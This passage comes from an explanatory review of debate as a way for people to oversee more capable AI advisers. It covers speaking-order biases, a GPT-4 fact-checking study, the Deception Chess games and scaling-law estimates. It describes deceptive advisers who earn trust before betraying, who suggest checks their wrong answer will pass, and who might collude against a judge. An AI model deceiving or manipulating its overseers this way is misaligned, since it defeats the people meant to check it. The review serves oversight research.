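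According to the overview in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a paper on medical diagnosis, distortion occurs whether a preference develops naturally or experimenters create it. This matters for the official, whose first preference may come only from the order in which two reports arrived. Distortion is also linked to choosing the worse of two options, according to the overview, and paying people to be accurate does not seem to prevent it.

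Even a little distortion can restore the advantage of going first. Suppose the official checks five claims from each adviser, but rejects one in twenty of the second adviser's claims that should have passed. She is then right 68% of the time if the truthful adviser came first and 48% if the deceptive one did. Without the distortion, she would be right 59% of the time in either order.

Memory may add to the problem. The review *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* covers experiments in which people misremembered facts in favour of the option that had been ahead early on. Most of the error came from remembering the leader as better than it was, and less from remembering its rival as worse. By Friday, the official may recall the first adviser's figures as more exact than they were. In discussing jurors who have read about a case before the trial, *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson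 decision making* warns that small biases can also grow as they affect later parts of a decision.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the official's first afternoon of checking. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered all 48 questions and got 36 (75%) right.

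For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. Half the participants also received six questions to look into, generated by GPT-4.

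The suggested questions did not help. Participants who received them chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 without any research would have scored 75%.

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even on the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. One explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

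Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident in an answer. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who begins 75% confident in an answer should rise to 80% if she finds nothing and drop to 33% if she finds a contradiction. If she weighs her findings correctly, she will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 66%.

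The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing. This is not conclusive, because it comes from only twelve questions, on which online sources may have been unusually misleading. It also doesn't show why participants would have made this mistake. Their explanations are consistent with forgetting that the same search would often fail to expose a wrong answer, but they may also have read what they found too favourably. Participants did learn something, since among those without the suggested questions, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

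The suggested questions can also mislead. Specialists reviewed those suggested for GPT-4's wrong answers and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. One participant reasoned that the AI's answer might be wrong if the research did not fit it, then followed the suggestions and found that everything fitted. GPT-4 was not trying to deceive anyone, but a deceptive adviser could deliberately suggest checks that its answer would pass. The official should therefore choose for herself which claims to check.

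This experiment tested only one adviser. Nobody argued for the other answer or told participants where to find a source that contradicted GPT-4. The experiment shows what may happen if the official researches the first report before she opens the second, but not whether the second report would then correct her.

An earlier experiment in the same paper by Recchia and colleagues gives weak evidence that it might. They recruited 192 people to answer similar questions with help from an older model, GPT-3.5, which scored 75% by itself. People who could only chat with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw an argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly worse than the model alone.

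Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from an earlier study in which people and a language model together did better than either alone. On factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, which would improve the joint score without any real checking. Harder questions may also just have led to longer conversations.

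### When speaking second is better

Going first can be a disadvantage. In a sequential debate, each adviser reads everything the other has written before replying. If there are three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's statements, but the first speaker can answer only two of the second's, because the debate ends after the second speaker's third statement.

Carro and colleagues tested whether speaking order affected the verdict in debates about moral dilemmas. In five of the six pairings of AI models, the model that spoke second won significantly more than half of its debates. The questions had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether speaking order affects accuracy. The judge was also an AI model, so the result may not apply to people.

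This differs from primacy and recency, the tendencies to give too much weight to what came first or last. Even a judge with perfect memory would hear one more rebuttal from the second speaker. The first speaker might have a good reply but no chance to give it.

The evidence on human judges suggests the opposite. In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, 63% of judges chose correctly when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% did when that debater spoke second. In debates without any rewritten speeches, the figures were 75% and 32%. The second speaker had the last word there too, but its main accusation did not respond to the first speaker's, so it had less of an advantage than in an ordinary sequential debate.

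Four stories are too few to support convincingly Liu and colleagues' claim that their design separates the effect of order from which side was right. They fixed the speaking order for each story, so the comparison is between two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first and two in which it spoke second. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. They tried to exploit early information more directly by making one side keep returning to an opening fact, but the effect of this could also have been due to chance.

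*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found a clearer advantage for the first speaker, but in a different kind of discussion. Two copies of a weaker AI model and one stronger model took turns discussing exam questions, then voted. When the weaker and stronger models had initially disagreed and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

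These systems could change their answers, so the first to respond could influence the others. The official's advisers, however, cannot persuade each other because their answers are fixed. The finding is more relevant to her colleagues if she asks them to discuss the reports, but it would need testing with people. A simple precaution is for everyone to write down a verdict before anyone speaks.

Order may matter most when the advisers are equally able. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, speaking last reduced the stronger model's influence, but by less when that model was much stronger than the others. Carro and colleagues found a clear advantage for the second speaker in every pairing except the most unequal one, in which o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of sequential debates. This evidence is only suggestive, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for debate, whose designers want evenly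 matched advisers.

The official does not know whether the first or the second speaker has the advantage, so she cannot protect herself by always discounting the same one. Any remedy has to work in both cases.

### Making the order matter less

Before opening either report, the official can decide how many of each adviser's claims to check, how to select them and what counts as a failure. An adviser then gains nothing by being easy to check first, and the official cannot stop checking as soon as she likes the result. This is the most useful remedy for a single decision, provided that she applies the same standard to both advisers. If she is stricter with the second, checking equal numbers of claims is not enough to remove the bias, as the example of the wrongly rejected claims showed.

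She can also wait until both reports have arrived and toss a coin to decide which to read first. This stops an adviser from arranging to be first. If the deceptive adviser would otherwise have been first, the coin toss raises the accuracy of the hurried rule from 23% to 59%. But the report she reads first may still affect how she reads the second. Random order works better for a developer who collects thousands of verdicts to train a system, because the errors remain but favour each side equally often.

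If she has two colleagues, she can ask each to start with a different report. Suppose both follow the hurried rule and would pick the same five claims from any given report. They will reach opposite verdicts 75% of the time, and she will then know that the checks have not settled the question. When they agree, they will be right 85% of the time. She learns no more than she would by checking five claims from each adviser herself, but when her colleagues disagree, she can see how little a single confident colleague would have known.

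Having the advisers write at the same time removes the second speaker's extra reply. In each round, both see only the earlier rounds, so each can answer the same number of statements. Carro and colleagues used this format in their experiment with 507 people. Because one statement still has to appear first on the page, they produced a second version of every debate with the order swapped. Writing simultaneously does not affect the order in which a judge checks the claims afterwards.

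It also seems sensible for the judge to reach no verdict until she has checked both sides. This prevents her from stopping early, but she can still form a preference. According to *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, distortion occurs even when people do not expect to make a final choice. Warnings are not reliable either. In *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury procedures, mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even though they had been told not to. They did so more when they were confident in the verdict they were leaning towards. Asking the judge for written reasons may not help if she gives them after the verdict, because the same preference can shape both.

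Liu and colleagues suggest that, before deciding, judges complete a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections. They cite research on courts in which similar tools made different judges' decisions more consistent. Consistent judges can still all be wrong, so the checklist needs testing on questions with known answers.

A stronger safeguard would be to hide which adviser made each claim. The official could give a colleague a shuffled list of ten claims, five from each report, and ask only whether each one matches its source. The colleague would then have less reason to treat one adviser's claims more leniently than the other's. They could still guess who made some of the claims, because a sentence about cracks in the roof obviously helps the adviser who recommends refusal. But they could check many figures, dates and quotations without knowing whose case they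 support.

These precautions remove a bias but don't make the checks more informative. With the pass rates assumed here, the official would need to check about 100 claims from each adviser to be right 96% of the time. She has to decide by Friday, and at ten minutes per claim the checks would take more than 33 hours.

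## What happens when the advisers far outmatch the judge

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge lacked information that the advisers had. The official also has less ability than the advisers, and chess is a fair test of that gap. Both players see the whole board, so the weaker player has all the evidence but may still not understand why a strong player wants to move a certain pawn. Chess programs now play far better than any person, so researchers can use one to check afterwards which adviser was right. Miller and colleagues proposed studying deceptive advisers in chess partly because such programs already exist.

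### The rules of Deception Chess

On Facebook in October 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, suggested a test of whether people could get useful help from AI systems they cannot trust. Three experts would advise a chess player, and two of them would be lying. A member of the forum LessWrong who writes as Zane turned the idea into a game. The player faces an opponent who would normally beat her but lose to her advisers. The honest adviser wants her to win, and the two liars want her to lose. The advisers are not allowed to use chess programs, because they have to be able to explain their own reasons.

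Readers pointed out that two advisers who disagree about a move could play on from there to see who wins, like the two Go programs in the original debate proposal. A liar could then win only by playing good moves. Zane banned playing out the game because nobody can try out a plan for advanced AI on another planet first. One reader doubted the ban would work, since advisers who argue about a move by naming replies to it are already partly playing out the game.

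### A player who won and trusted a liar

*Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game, in which the player, Alex, had one honest adviser, Zane, and two deceptive ones, Aphyer and Adam. Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and his advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane, who wrote the account, put the opponent, a program on Chess.com, at 1200 to 1300. Alex was about 400 points weaker, so without help he could have expected to lose about ten games in eleven. He and his advisers discussed the moves in a group chat for two and a half hours.

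Alex won. Shortly before the end, Adam had admitted to lying, so Alex only had to say which of the other two was honest. He gave Aphyer a 70% chance of being honest.

Aphyer had deliberately earned this trust by giving mostly good advice, planning to betray Alex later. Once, when Adam and Zane recommended the same move, Aphyer said he might prefer another, and Alex played it without asking the other two. But the program made so many mistakes that Aphyer never got the chance to betray him. Aphyer thought he could probably have ruined Alex's position if the program had lasted another fifteen moves, which makes the win less reassuring. Adam did more damage by lying sooner. At move 17 he suggested a pawn push that was a serious mistake, and Zane missed the reply that exploited it.

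At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, the deceptive adviser, privately thought it was the best move too, so he tried to put Alex off it by claiming that Black might trap the queen and that Zane was probably plotting against him. Alex chose a quieter move and trusted Aphyer more. Later analysis with a chess program showed that Black really could have trapped the queen, so the worry Aphyer had made up may have saved Alex from losing the game.

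At move 30, Zane recommended a pawn sacrifice that he thought would lead to an easy win. The others found it suspicious and Alex refused, but one move later Alex pushed the same pawn and the program lost its queen. Zane wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending good moves that look bad. That might preserve the judge's trust, but the judge would miss some of the best advice. One reader suggested that the adviser could instead name the move it thinks best, admit that the move looks suspicious and offer a safer alternative.

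Stubbornness was no guide to honesty either. Adam kept recommending a king move that everybody else thought was bad. He felt he could not back down, since an honest adviser would not change its mind just because two liars disagreed. If honest and deceptive advisers are both stubborn, stubbornness gives the judge almost no evidence about who is honest.

Alex managed without knowing whom to trust by concentrating on the moves. Every move he played had the support of at least one adviser, he took agreement among all three as a strong sign, and he avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This is the fourth view in practice, but it depends on recognising good moves, and Alex doubted that it would work with a larger gap in skill.

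### A player who spotted the liars and lost

In the second game, the gap was wider. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent was a program the site rated at 1400, which was probably too high. At move 22, Blake, a dishonest adviser, told Max to capture a rook. Conor, the honest one, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and captured the rook immediately, although the game ended with most of an hour left. The program took his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later.

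Afterwards, Max was sure Blake had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max therefore lost despite judging his advisers correctly, whereas Alex had misjudged his and still won. Max may have become sure about Blake only after losing his queen, which was too late to help him much.

Max could not follow more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. Zane noticed that this made it harder for Conor to justify his advice and gave the liars a bigger advantage than in the first game.

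Max also had trouble with chess notation. At move 15 the advisers suggested moving one pawn, and he moved the one next to it by mistake. An early bishop move may have been a similar misunderstanding. Zane thought this confusion made the game a poorer test. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who take advice from AI will also be confused about basic things and that a good adviser should prevent such mistakes. Another replied that nobody would give a hard programming task to someone who had never written a line of code.

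The official may well misread a technical term, so a realistic test should include that kind of confusion. But if she would make the same mistake with two honest advisers, the mistake does not show that she is bad at dealing with liars. Before the games, a volunteer suggested that the player also play some games with only honest advisers, which would have separated confusion from difficulty dealing with liars. Zane never ran those games and organised only these two.

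### A single decision

The games were easier than the official's problem in one way. As he played, Alex could see that some advice had turned out badly and remember who had given it. The official has to make a single decision without such feedback.

Richard Willis, another LessWrong member, published a written test in November 2023 that is closer to her situation. He showed readers a chess position and a debate he had written between two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, then asked the readers to choose a move. The truthful adviser recommended that Black offer an exchange of queens, and the deceptive one recommended that Black exchange them at once.

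Five readers explained their choices in the comments, and only two picked the better move. The two strongest players among them, rated 2100 and 1900, were both wrong. One of the two who were right relied on a guess about Willis. The exchange looked like the more natural move, so this reader suspected that Willis had found the other one with a computer.

A weaker player, rated about 1450, first sided with the truthful adviser and then tried to check its longest sequence of moves. The player found the sequence too hard to follow and took this as a sign of deception. By then they were too tired to check the deceptive adviser as closely, and they chose its move. Checking one side first can therefore also count against that side if the judge mistakes difficulty for dishonesty.

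Willis conceded to a reader that he had picked a poor position, because Black was better off after either move. The reader also noticed that both moves were probably better than the one they would have chosen alone. Deceptive advice does less harm when it is still better than what the judge would have done without it.

The choice mattered more in a second position, where a chess program rated White about two pawns ahead after the truthful adviser's move and two pawns behind after the deceptive adviser's. Readers could question both advisers, but the advisers did not reply to each other. The player rated 1450 asked them about several continuations. The player also pretended to distrust both advisers and asked each to compare two other moves, hoping to expose the deceptive one, but ended up 75% confident in the deceptive adviser.

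They had never asked about the one reply that made its move a mistake. The ability gap was so wide that even after a program showed them that reply and the next six moves, they could not see why Black was winning.

Another reader, rated about 1400, chose the truthful adviser both times, because the deceptive ones proposed drastic changes without covering all the opponent's replies. This might be a useful sign of deception, but Willis said that different readers found different things suspicious.

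Willis concluded that debate is not a good safety technique. He argued that when the ability gap is too large, the judge can follow only general principles, and both advisers can appeal to those equally well. The right move depends on details the judge cannot assess.

His test is too small to establish this. Willis was a weaker player than at least one of his judges, and nobody tried the positions without advice for comparison. In the second position, the truthful adviser had no chance to point out the reply the judge had missed. But his explanation fits what happened to Max and would also fit the official's dispute over the flow equation.

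### Chess masters and better liars

The advisers in these games were only modestly better at chess than the players they advised. Zane suspected that a beginner advised by someone like Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, might do no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The deceptive advisers also made mistakes, and one of them accidentally rescued Alex at move 21. A deceptive adviser who understood chess much better would probably not have done so.

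Zane also worried that a deceptive AI would get many more chances than Aphyer and Adam had. Suppose a player has an 80% probability of choosing correctly at each critical moment and loses after one mistake. The player will survive three such moments 51% of the time, but ten only 11% of the time. The official has only one decision this week, but a ministry that relies on the same advisers for years will face many.

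Aphyer guessed in 2023 that AI might surpass people at social deception later than at most other things. In a later experiment, AI systems outdid champion debaters at changing people's opinions. That makes his guess seem less likely to be right, although the experiment measured persuasion rather than skill at lying.

### How accuracy changes with the gap

To know how far the official can rely on a debate, we would need to measure judges' accuracy at different gaps in ability between debaters and judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models in every role. It used 13 models as debaters and judges, with 20 questions from each of four sets. It measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

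More capable judges were right more often on three of the four sets, but greater ability did not make debaters better at misleading them. If this also holds for people, the official's weakness in geology matters more than how clever her advisers are.

Engels and colleagues estimate that with a gap of 400 points between the weak judge and the strong system, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. This figure assumes the best number of steps between the two, with models of intermediate ability checking one another. By their estimates, a single debate across the whole gap would therefore do no better.

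The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart and nobody observed a debate with a gap of 400. The paper also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and notes that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Other results suggest that more able advisers can help the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters made AI judges slightly more accurate across a range of tasks. The experiment with programming problems and puzzles suggested that a judge needs a more able critic to benefit at all. Neither study shows when the gap in ability becomes too wide for a human judge.

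Carro and colleagues tested people and eight AI models as judges of the same kind of debate. They estimated that the gap between debater and judge was largest for people and small open models, and smallest for leading commercial models. The benefit of debate did not follow the size of the gap. Debate helped people and one commercial model, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but not another, Claude Sonnet 4. People also had more room to improve than the commercial models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

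*Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* provides some evidence about how people of different ability use advice, but only good advice. In an experiment at chess tournaments in Lebanon, players judged which side was ahead in 20 positions and by how much. They stuck to their first ideas so firmly that they lost much of the benefit of the advice, and the weakest players lost the most. Similarly, an official who knows nothing about salt might do worse by distrusting both advisers and relying on a bad idea of her own than by following either adviser.

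None of these studies varied the skill gap between advisers and judge when a human had to choose between a truthful and a deceptive adviser. A reader of the first Deception Chess game proposed first running a simpler experiment with no lying. A player would consult two chess programs of different strength without knowing which was which, then repeat this with stronger pairs. The results could show whether a weak player finds it easier to tell a program rated 1800 from one rated 2100 or one rated 2700 from one rated 3300, and whether players tend to side with the worse program because its ideas are closer to their own. The reader decided not to run the experiment, doubting that any result would change people's minds about AI.
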